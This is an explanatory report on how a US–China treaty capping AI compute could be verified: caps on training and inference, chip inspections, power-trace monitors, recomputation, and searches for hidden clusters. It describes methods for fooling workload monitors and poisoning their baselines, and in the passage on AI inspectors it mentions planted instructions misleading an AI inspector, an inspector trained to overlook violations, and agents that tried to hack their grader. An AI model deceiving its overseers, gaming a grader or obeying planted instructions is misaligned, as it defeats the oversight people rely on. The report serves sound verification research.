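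Cheaper hardware also makes caps harder to enforce because more people can afford to break them. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 per cent more performance each year. If this continues, the capacity of sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, will cost about $46,000 in 2031. Many more small companies could then own a cluster that the treaty requires inspectors to monitor.

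### Capping inference

Developers can also get better results from a model without more training by letting it work longer on each problem. On some tests, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, according to a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A cap on training would not prevent most of these gains.

Aguirre's second cap, on FLOP/s, is meant to catch it, but the cap is set very high. He estimates that a model working at the pace of human thought needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, so a single system running at the 10^20 FLOP/s limit could consist of 10,000 to 100,000 copies working together. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff between them. If each copy were as capable as one of those employees, the cap would allow a laboratory with the equivalent of a larger technical staff than all those companies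 combined, so it wouldn't prevent recursive self-improvement. A limit of 10^17 FLOP/s, enough for 10 to 100 copies, would be a more serious obstacle, though a company could still run many separate systems and have people carry ideas between them.

FLOP/s is also an imperfect measure of inference, which depends on memory and the connections between chips too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. On those figures, a system at the cap could do about 1.8 times as much work at the end of the year as at the beginning.

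Scher and colleagues didn't limit inference in their draft treaty because, in August 2025, it wasn't obvious that existing models could do much towards building superintelligence. They wrote that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments will have to control inference as well as training, which will be more invasive. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, mostly because AI is helping with research, suggests that this point may have come. A treaty signed now would probably need to limit inference too.

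AI that does research also makes any cap ineffective sooner. If it doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, a cap that would have lasted 6.3 years lasts about 3.1. The acceleration may not go on forever, because experiments need chips. A July 2026 report in the same Epoch AI list argues that even millions of virtual researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results. But a fixed cap would still have to remain effective until progress slowed.

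### Lowering the cap

Both proposals allow the cap to be lowered as methods improve. To keep the same margin, the agency would have to divide the cap by *a* every year. The treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 10^22 in a little over four years at a threefold annual reduction, or in two years at a tenfold one. Training that anyone may now do without permission would be illegal by then.

The smallest cluster that inspectors have to watch shrinks at the same rate. Scher and colleagues accept this, and it is one of their main reasons for wanting to slow research. Starting from sixteen H100s, the limit falls to a single chip in two and a half years if *a* is 3, and in just over a year if *a* is 10. MIRI says that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so at the slower rate the limit would reach home computers a year or two after that. Scher and colleagues doubt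 that anyone could monitor home computers and think no one should. Aguirre concedes that even if the requirement falls only 2.5-fold a year, a compute limit won't be useful "for very long".

A hard limit also faces political obstacles. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could lower a threshold in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, both the United States and China would have to agree to keep it lower. A government whose companies were close to something valuable might refuse, and the threshold would go back up.

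Lowering the cap doesn't remove models that already exist. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Once people have copies of these models, the agency can only try to prevent further training.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues conclude that governments have to slow *a* itself. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and say that they aren't excited about it. Their draft would cover four kinds of work:

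1. Training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.
2. Methods for spreading training over many places, or for evading the limits.
3. Better ways to manufacture AI chips.
4. Faster or more efficient designs for AI chips.

A technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which only to monitor. Countries couldn't fund, publish or teach the banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, robotics or climate models, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

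The second item is there because of distributed training. If somebody connected a hundred clusters of sixteen H100s through the internet, and the connections did not slow the training, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days instead of the five years one cluster would need. This would still be illegal, because the limit applies to the whole run and the treaty treats chips that work together as one cluster. But a hundred small clusters are harder to notice than one large one. Training a large model currently requires very fast connections between chips, and Scher and colleagues want to keep it that way.

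They think enforcement is possible because few people are critical to frontier AI, probably hundreds by their estimate. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

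The drawbacks would be considerable. Researchers who had broken no law would have to report their jobs and submit to interviews with foreign officials. An American ban on publication might not be constitutional. Since 1946 American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

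The hope that a limit would do almost no damage outside AI also looks too optimistic. Some of the processes used to make AI chips also make smartphone chips, so a ban on better manufacturing would probably slow progress on those too. More efficient chips also save electricity, but Scher and colleagues want to ban them, partly because a data centre that uses less power is easier to hide.

The restrictions are also the part of the treaty where cheating is hardest to detect. A large programme would need many chips and people, and intelligence agencies would probably notice it. But Scher and colleagues concede that work on a different approach to AI might take only a few researchers and ordinary computers. A government that cheated in this way could gain a lot without breaking any limit on compute. If its methods improved threefold a year while everyone else's stood still, after six years a run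 of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what used to take about 7 × 10^26. Inspectors might catch this, because they would see the code for any declared run above 10^22 FLOP and could recognise methods that weren't on the approved list. But nobody would inspect smaller runs, and after the same six years a legal run just under 10^22 FLOP would achieve what used to take about 7 × 10^24, more than twice what DeepSeek used to train V3.

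## How could rivals check each other's declared data centres?

A government that accepts a cap on compute will want to know whether its rival is keeping to it. Inspectors can start with the data centres the rival has declared. Finding undeclared ones is a separate problem.

Suppose China declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s and says that it only runs existing models for customers. American inspectors would have to check that all the chips are there, stay there, and are used only as declared. Chinese inspectors would do the same in the United States. At 40 per cent utilisation, the whole site could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, so inspectors could not enforce that limit with yearly visits.

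### Counting the chips and locating them

On-site inspection is the method closest to being ready, because it needs no new technology, only permission to enter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study for MIRI by Scher and Thiergart (2024), suggests that inspectors could visit the site, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that none leave. The inspectors could also compare serial numbers with the manufacturers' shipping records and put tamper-evident seals on the server racks. The seals can't stop anyone from taking a chip, but they show at the next visit if somebody has opened a rack.

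Under the draft treaty, if inspectors can't work out what some chips are doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this fallback makes declared sites manageable even if every more sophisticated method fails, because somebody can always cut the power to the building. They add that declared sites can still be checked as compute thresholds fall, since inspectors monitor every chip anyway, though the cost rises with the number of sites. But a country that had to switch off much of its industry to prove its honesty would probably leave the agreement, so the more sophisticated methods are still worth having.

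A chip could also help to prove its own location. A server at a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply arrives after a time *T*, the signal has covered the distance *d* twice. It can't have travelled faster than light, whose speed is *c*, so

2*d* ≤ *cT*, and therefore *d* ≤ *cT*/2.

Light travels 300,000 km per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. The operator can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer than it is, because no signal travels faster than light.

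Timing a chip's replies gives only a rough location. A reply within 10 milliseconds to a server in Beijing proves that the chip isn't in California, but it could be in Shanghai or Seoul. More servers narrow the area, but placing a chip within 15 km of a server would require a reply within a tenth of a millisecond. Governments may like the imprecision, because the replies can prove that a chip hasn't left the country without revealing which building it is in.

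Scher and Thiergart worry most that someone might extract a chip's secret key. A cheap device near the server could then answer in place of the chip while the chip worked on another continent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes the software version of this method as near-term and the version built into the hardware as still needing research.

### Limiting what the chips can do

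Inspectors have less to watch if the chips can't easily do forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart are relatively hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model's weights, while a model that is only answering questions has to send out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore divide the data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups.

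If a model has 100 billion weights and each gradient takes two bytes, a group has to send 200 gigabytes after each step of training. Over a link that carries one megabyte a second, that would take more than two days, and training takes many thousands of steps. The same link could still carry over 100,000 words of text a second.

Connection limits need only small changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code. But developers are getting better at training with less communication. A single group of chips could also train a model by itself. On the same assumptions as before, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months. So connection limits are much better at preventing a frontier training run than at enforcing a cap as low as the treaty's.

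Under a metered licence, a chip would count its operations and stop when it had used up its allowance, unless it received a new licence with a valid signature. An allowance of 10^20 FLOP would last an H100 about three days. If a government threw out the inspectors, its existing licences would still run out. Aguirre wants chips to enforce his caps through security features like those in modern phones.

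The difficulty is deciding who controls the chips' licences and off-switches. If Washington controls them alone, it can switch off Chinese industry whenever it likes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. But requiring everyone's approval to stop the chips would let a cheating country veto its own punishment, and requiring it to renew a licence would let any one country shut down the others. Letting a majority of several parties decide might be an acceptable compromise, but the United States and China would each have to trust the rest not to side with the other. The technology isn't ready either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists on-chip metering, hardware-enforced licences and hardware off-switches as still at the research stage.

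### Telling training from inference

If the chips can still train models, inspectors need to know whether they do. The chips' electricity use is one clue. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while it ran seventeen AI models and twenty-five other kinds of work. Their software could use five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before.

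Power measurements can distinguish training from inference because training has extra steps. In both, data passes forward through the network to produce an answer. In training, the chip then works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and updates the weights. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. Chips already report their own power use, but the operator controls the software that reads it and could substitute old readings. An inspector's own power probe avoids that problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

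Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to fool their detector with four methods, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The most successful method hid short bursts of low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, among inference. A detector trained on the other three methods caught this one only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised the detection rate to at least 98 per cent.

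An inspector can't collect examples of every way to hide prohibited work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore describes a monitor built only from recordings of permitted work, which flags anything that looks different. It caught all 188 episodes in which training was hidden by alternating it with inference, usually within about three seconds.

The monitor was also easy to sabotage. Its alarm threshold came from 340 five-second recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 recordings of training, totalling 90 seconds, the monitor completely missed one disguise, in which training ran alongside inference. There was no sign of a fault, and the monitor still caught undisguised training, so a simple test wouldn't have revealed the problem. Inspectors therefore need another way to be sure what the chip is doing during the first recordings, because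 they can't yet tell from its power use.

Scale is another problem. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, our data centre would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, and inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a forbidden run would probably set off alarms on many chips for days. But nobody knows how well this works on a real cluster. Both experiments used a single chip, and the model in Kimpson's experiment had 168 million weights, about 1/4,000 of the number in DeepSeek-V3.

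Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference, because much of this training consists of the model generating answers, which is inference. An operator could generate the answers at a declared site and send them to a secret site that updates the model. A rival checking the declared chips would then correctly find that they ran only inference.

### Recomputing a sample of the work

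Inspectors can learn more by rerunning some of the data centre's jobs. The operator keeps a full record of every job, including the code, data, weights and results, and gives the inspectors a hash of each record. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can work out the file from it. Later the inspectors choose some records at random, and the operator must send the originals to a secure facility, which checks that they match the hashes and reruns the jobs.

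For a permitted training run, the operator would save the weights at regular intervals, and inspectors would rerun a few segments of the training between consecutive saves. If the results match the saved weights, and the declared jobs account for nearly all the work the site could have done, there is little capacity left for a secret run.

Checking a small sample of records can be enough to detect false reporting. If a fraction *p* of the records are false, the chance that *k* random checks miss all of them is (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would catch false reporting of 0.1 per cent with 96 per cent confidence, however many records there are. The table applies the same formula to our data centre. It assumes that every record represents an equal amount of computation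 and that repeating the computation always exposes a false record.

| Share of the 10,000 chips secretly training | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Checks needed in that time for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 days | 29 |
| 1% | 10 months | 299 |
| 0.1% | 8 years | 2,995 |

A cheat who uses fewer chips is harder to detect but takes longer to reach the limit, which gives inspectors more time for checks. This trade-off helps inspectors less at a giant site. Colossus 2 has 150 times as many chips, so 0.1 per cent of them would reach the limit in less than 20 days, and inspectors would need about 150 checks a day.

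Inspectors who check a job by rerunning it often get a slightly different result, because chips round numbers differently when they add them in a different order. The inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, and an operator may be able to hide something in them. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem.

The operator might also leave a job out of the records. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues designed a device to monitor every cable that connects the data centre to the outside world. It would hash everything that passed through and remove hidden signals from the timing and addressing of the messages. Passive optical splitters would give both countries a copy of the light in the cable, so each could check the other's equipment and neither would have to trust a processor made by its rival.

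Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but so far it is only a design. It is meant to keep the results of a secret job from leaving through the cables. It can't stop the job from running, so guards would still have to keep people from carrying the results out on a disk. It would also do little about a system that does secret AI research and uses the results inside the same building.

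### Checking without revealing secrets

These checks would give inspectors an opportunity to spy. They might steal a model's weights, learn how a company trains it or find out what an army uses it for. A country that reveals enough to prove its honesty may therefore make itself vulnerable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford study, treats this conflict between transparency and security as the central political difficulty for some agreements. The United States has more to lose from theft while it is ahead, so it may be more reluctant than its rival to let inspectors in.

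One proposed solution is a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard jointly. Agreed programs check the operator's records inside it, and only the result leaves. This protects the inspectors' secrets as well as the operator's. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and an operator who knew the questions could train the model to pass.

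Simpler versions already work between organisations that are not enemies. According to *AI Verification* (Harack 2026), the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown that several parties can inspect a program and then run it on one another's private data. Such schemes rely on confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that is meant to hide data even from the machine's owner. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

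Each country also has reason to distrust the other's chips. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so Beijing would find it hard to rule out that an American security feature also served American intelligence. They therefore prefer devices outside the chip. These don't have to be fast enough to run AI, so the two countries could make them together in an older factory, where each could watch the process.

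An AI inspector might read the operator's records inside the neutral data centre, give a yes-or-no verdict and then have its memory erased. A thousand such verdicts could reveal at most 1,000 bits, while a model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion. A human inspector would remember far more than 1,000 bits from reading the same records.

Both governments would have to trust the same AI inspector. The operator could plant instructions in the records to mislead it, or the country that trained it could have taught it to overlook certain things. Even if no government had tampered with it, it might not be honest, since OpenAI's agents have already tried to hack the program that graded their work. Scher and Thiergart accept that this approach depends on favourable developments in AI. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests a more modest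 use, in which a company's own agents, or trusted outside ones, search its files for possible violations and people review what they find. That could save inspectors a great deal of reading, but if the company's own agents reported no violations, that wouldn't prove there were none.

Military sites are harder to check. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can visit the data centres without seeing that equipment. They rate rules for AI-enabled weapons as barely verifiable today and only somewhat more verifiable after five years of serious effort. The Shenzhen pledge on military decisions may therefore be among the hardest to check.

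### How soon could these methods be ready?

The three main studies agree that checks by people could begin first and that the technical methods need work. They differ somewhat on how much work the methods need and how far to trust the people doing the checks.

| Study | Ready soonest | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes | Most other methods, which need years of research |
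| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence | Chip features, network taps and power sensors, which cheats could probably get round for now |
| Harack and colleagues | Checks based on personnel; perhaps some devices outside the chip, after several months of focused work | Rules on what data centres compute, which they think could be verifiable after five years of serious effort |

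Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, power monitors and similar sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering. Ideally, each could expose a violation by itself, so a rival that cheated would have to defeat all six. The researchers found plausible ways to deal with every obstacle they identified, but many of the technologies had not been built or properly tested.

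Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The more cautious view seems right for a secret state project, since an engineer in a Chinese military laboratory could lose much more by speaking to inspectors than an engineer at an American company, who might lose a job.

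Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency and that algorithms improve quickly. They still expect checks on data centres to become possible, which is encouraging. But their five-year timeline, counted from mid-2025, ends in 2030, and the serious effort it depends on has barely begun. If Amodei is even roughly right that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet by September 2027, the first agreement would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and switched-off chips.

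This is especially awkward for Aguirre's plan, *Keep the Future Human*. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and his was the only one without on-site inspectors. It relies instead on signed records, limits on connections and switches built into the hardware. Aguirre could easily add inspectors, and would probably have to if governments wanted to start soon.

Engineers have begun to build prototypes. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot, run on a rack of H200s, that combines network taps with recomputation. Amodo also hosted the chip that Kimpson used. The start-up Lucid Computing has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes its findings, including failures. These attacks matter more than another successful demonstration, because governments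 are unlikely to rely on a device that only its makers have tried to fool. Amodo gives no results yet from the pilot or the test site.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published jointly by Chinese and Western researchers in November 2026, discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust. The researchers don't speak for their governments, but Beijing is more likely to accept a method that Chinese engineers have helped to design and test for weaknesses than one developed in California without them.

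### How much do inspectors have to catch?

Some dangerous changes to a model need very little computing power. If removing its safeguards took 10^20 FLOP of extra training, one H100 could do it in three days, and turning a chatbot into an agent may require no training at all. Inspectors can't expect power sensors or compute accounts to reveal either change. They could test the model the data centre is running and use its hash to check that the operator hasn't swapped it for a safer one, but their tests could still miss an ability.

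Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that perfect verification is impossible, and that cheating only has to be detectable enough, and damaging enough to the cheater, to make compliance the rational choice. A treaty against superintelligence mainly needs to let other countries see a large breach early enough to stop it. They have to notice, confirm and respond to the breach in less time than the cheating country needs to finish.

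The gap between the legal limit and the dangerous level gives inspectors and governments some time to act. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10^27 FLOP to train, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit. A data centre with 10,000 chips would need eight years to reach that level, so even an annual inspection might be enough. Colossus 2 would need 19 days. If inspectors took a week to confirm a violation there and governments took another month to agree on a response, the training run would finish before anyone acted. Very large sites therefore need continuous monitoring and physical limits on what their chips can do, or else a treaty has to split them into smaller sites.

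Better algorithms shorten these times. If the compute needed for the dangerous system fell threefold a year, then after two years the eight years would shrink to less than one, and Colossus 2 would need about two days.

A government could also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors. Baker and colleagues point out that other countries could presume that a refusal to cooperate means a violation, as they do with nuclear programmes. They would then know about the breach on the first day, but at a site like Colossus 2 they would have less than three weeks to respond.

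## How would a secret project be found, and how far could it get?

Inspectors can watch every declared data centre closely and still miss a forbidden training run elsewhere. A government could sign the treaty, declare most of its chips and use the rest in secret. For the countries that hold back, this is worse than an open breach, because they would keep holding back while their rival overtook them.

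Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three jobs: keeping declared chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. But if governments track all new production, they need to search only once, when the treaty begins, because the hidden stock can't grow afterwards.

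### How far hidden chips could get

The table assumes, as before, that H100s run at 40 per cent utilisation. It also assumes that all the hidden chips can work together.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | just under 10 months |
| 1 million | 42 minutes | 29 days |

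One H100 performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year at this rate, so reaching MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP within a year takes 80 chips, and reaching Aguirre's limit of 10^27 takes 80,000. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. If these were all H100s, inspectors could lose track of no more than one in 250,000 and still be sure that nobody could secretly pass MIRI's limit within a year. For Aguirre's limit, they could lose track of one in 250. It's hard to imagine any government tracking chips accurately enough to enforce MIRI's limit, but enforcing Aguirre's may be feasible.

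A low cap is easier to break in secret than a high one, but breaking it does less harm. A country that secretly passes 10^24 FLOP gains very little, since DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, took three times as much to train. The secret project would have to continue for a long time before it had anything that other countries needed to fear. Under Aguirre's cap, every country may legally own a system trained with almost 10^27 FLOP, so a country that cheats starts much closer to a dangerous system.

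The hidden stock of chips that other countries can tolerate also shrinks as algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10^27 FLOP today, which 80,000 chips could supply in a year. If that requirement falls threefold a year, about 9,000 chips could supply it in a year after two years of progress. If it falls tenfold a year, 800 could.

The table may also understate what small clusters could do, because a secret project doesn't have to train a new model from scratch. It could copy the weights of an existing model and run it on its chips as a team of researchers. On Aguirre's figures, 10,000 H100s could run 1,000 to 10,000 copies at the pace of human thought. Hidden chips also achieve more if declared chips do part of the work, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests that in reinforcement learning the hidden chips might need to do as little as 5 per cent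 of it.

### Counting what the factories made

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings. Buildings can be hard to find, and as distributed training improves, many small sites will be able to do the work of one large site. Chips come from a handful of factories, so inspectors can in principle work out how many are missing by adding up everything those factories made and subtracting what countries have declared or can prove they destroyed.

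This should work fairly well for chips made after the treaty begins. The problem is the millions that companies have already sold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. It could trace another 1.12 million only to China as a whole, and it attributed the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

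They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very high, since a million H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP in about a month. But a single government could have a cluster that large only if it had collected nearly all the world's missing chips, and many of those probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has surveyed.

Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the world's total. It looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so a treaty that required declarations would do much better. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the AI Futures Project's Plan A, write that about 99 per cent of AI compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare. Both figures can be right, because outsiders may not have found every data centre that a country could declare.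 But even if countries declared 99 per cent, the remaining 1 per cent of 20.2 million chips would be about 200,000, more than twice as many as it takes to reach 10^27 FLOP in a year.

Smuggling makes the Chinese total especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. If China declared 400,000 smuggled chips, American officials would have no good way to tell whether that was all of them. The gap between the low and high estimates is about sixteen times the 80,000 chips that matter under Aguirre's cap.

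Trade records can prove that somebody diverted a particular shipment, but they are much less useful for estimating how many chips were smuggled in total. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 430 H100s at 2025 prices. Even if Epoch AI's lowest estimate is right, smugglers must have moved hundreds of times that many.

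Investigators can also look for other purchases. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, and that suppliers' documents could reveal an undeclared site. These records help most with imported equipment, because if the supplier and the secret project are in the same country, its government can decide what foreign inspectors read.

### Looking for heat and electricity

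Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat often reveals a data centre. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that it could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but would need rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Buildings of that size rarely have them. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

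A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested how well a classifier could recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every one above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. This is one study using public images, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do considerably better. But nobody had tried to hide the sites in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100 chips would be difficult to hide, but they don't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000.

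Satellites can photograph a site without the country's permission, but their pictures show only the outside of buildings. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures from better angles, but they have the same limit, and a government can close its airspace to them.

Electricity records are another way to narrow the search. Most businesses use less power at night, while a data centre draws nearly the same amount around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. Inspectors could visit that many, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same steady demand, and officials have identified 137 mines in the United States alone. If the threshold is lowered to 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s, there are 10,000 to 30,000 known data centres, and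 millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power.

The records also belong to electricity companies, which may answer to the government that is cheating. The records are therefore much better for finding a company that hides from its own government than for finding a secret state project.

| Method | What it can find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounts | Missing chips, however many buildings they are in | Old sales with poor records, and where the chips are |
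| Satellites | Most sites above about 10,000 H100s if nobody hides them | Most smaller sites, and perhaps some large hidden ones |
| Electricity records | Large, steady users of power | Small sites, and sites whose records the state controls |
| Supplier records | Large orders of specialised equipment | Ordinary equipment, and purchases inside a closed country |
| Staff and whistleblowers | Projects of any size that enough people know about | Small, loyal teams |

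### People who know

Human sources may be the best hope of finding small sites. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could still work if a project were spread over many small clusters. The employment checks that Scher and colleagues propose would help too. If several well-known engineers stop publishing and can't explain their new jobs, an intelligence agency could start its search with them.

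The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose that each of them has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. It is also 18 per cent with 200 people if each has only a 0.1 per cent chance, which may be more realistic in a military laboratory. A treaty can make reporting more likely by offering informers asylum and protecting their families, though it can't protect anyone who is caught before leaving.

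AI is likely to make human sources less useful. If AI agents do most of the programming and run most of the experiments, a secret project needs fewer engineers and can choose the most loyal ones.

Governments would combine all these methods and add intercepted messages and spies. There is little public information about how well that works. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop and use their own means of monitoring AI compute, which suggests it doesn't consider the existing ones adequate.

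### Finding it in time

Inspectors also have to find a secret project before it finishes. Suppose they want a 95 per cent chance of finding a site before it reaches 10^27 FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100s would take eight years to get there, so a 31 per cent chance of finding it each year is enough. A site with 100,000 would take less than ten months, so inspectors would need a chance equivalent to about 98 per cent a year.

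Large sites are easier to find, and searchers can look for them during construction, before the chips arrive. Looking early helps a great deal with a new building, but less if the government has put its chips in an existing one.

The most dangerous secret project would probably use between about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Satellites are less reliable at finding clusters of that size when they are deliberately hidden, and the project could finish within a few years or even months. A cluster of 1,000 H100s is very hard to find but too slow to do much training, while a cluster of a million would be extremely difficult to conceal.

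### How far behind would a secret project be?

In AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, all AI research is public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. A secret project could therefore read about every new method. The group accepts this because algorithms spread to covert projects but compute doesn't, as one of its members writes in *Additional research for Plan A*. Plan A lets legal projects improve mainly by adding chips, which a secret project can't easily do.

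A reader's comment on the same post quotes the group's estimate that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and that both governments are competent. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is high because the scenario is set at a time when the world has far more chips. The group replied that this figure doesn't yet allow for the chance of detection. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects and still consider the question very uncertain.

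The same shares of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. If they were H100s, 20,000 would take four years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and 280,000 would take three to four months.

A secret project's share of the world's compute gives a rough idea of how far it would lag behind the largest legal project. Suppose the legal project uses 10 per cent of the world's compute, and the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year. A secret project with 1 per cent has a tenth as much compute and is about 1.4 years behind. With 0.1 per cent, it is about 2.9 years behind. The real delay could be longer, because a secret project is likely to have fewer researchers and can't ask outsiders for help.

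But a secret project stays behind only if the legal ones keep advancing. Under MIRI's treaty they stop, so the secret project eventually passes them, however slowly it works. Rodriguez and Cox report the hopeful claim that a covert project couldn't keep pace with the open ones, but this supports a halt much less than it supports Plan A. A halt depends on other countries finding the project before it becomes dangerous.

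Both kinds of agreement work better if they start early. *Additional research for Plan A* treats covert projects as a much greater concern if an agreement begins when AI is already doing most AI research. By then, a few copied files and a modest number of chips might be enough to continue the research in secret.

### Suspicion without proof

Intelligence agencies may often suspect a secret project without being able to prove it exists. A government can demand to inspect a suspected site, but only if it knows where the site is. If it doesn't, it may have to choose between tolerating a possible secret project and leaving the agreement and building AI itself.

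A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that no secret project exists if the search was likely to find one. Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is secretly building autonomous AI. If a search that would find 90 per cent of such projects finds none, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If the search would find only 10 per cent of them, the chance is still about 28 per cent.

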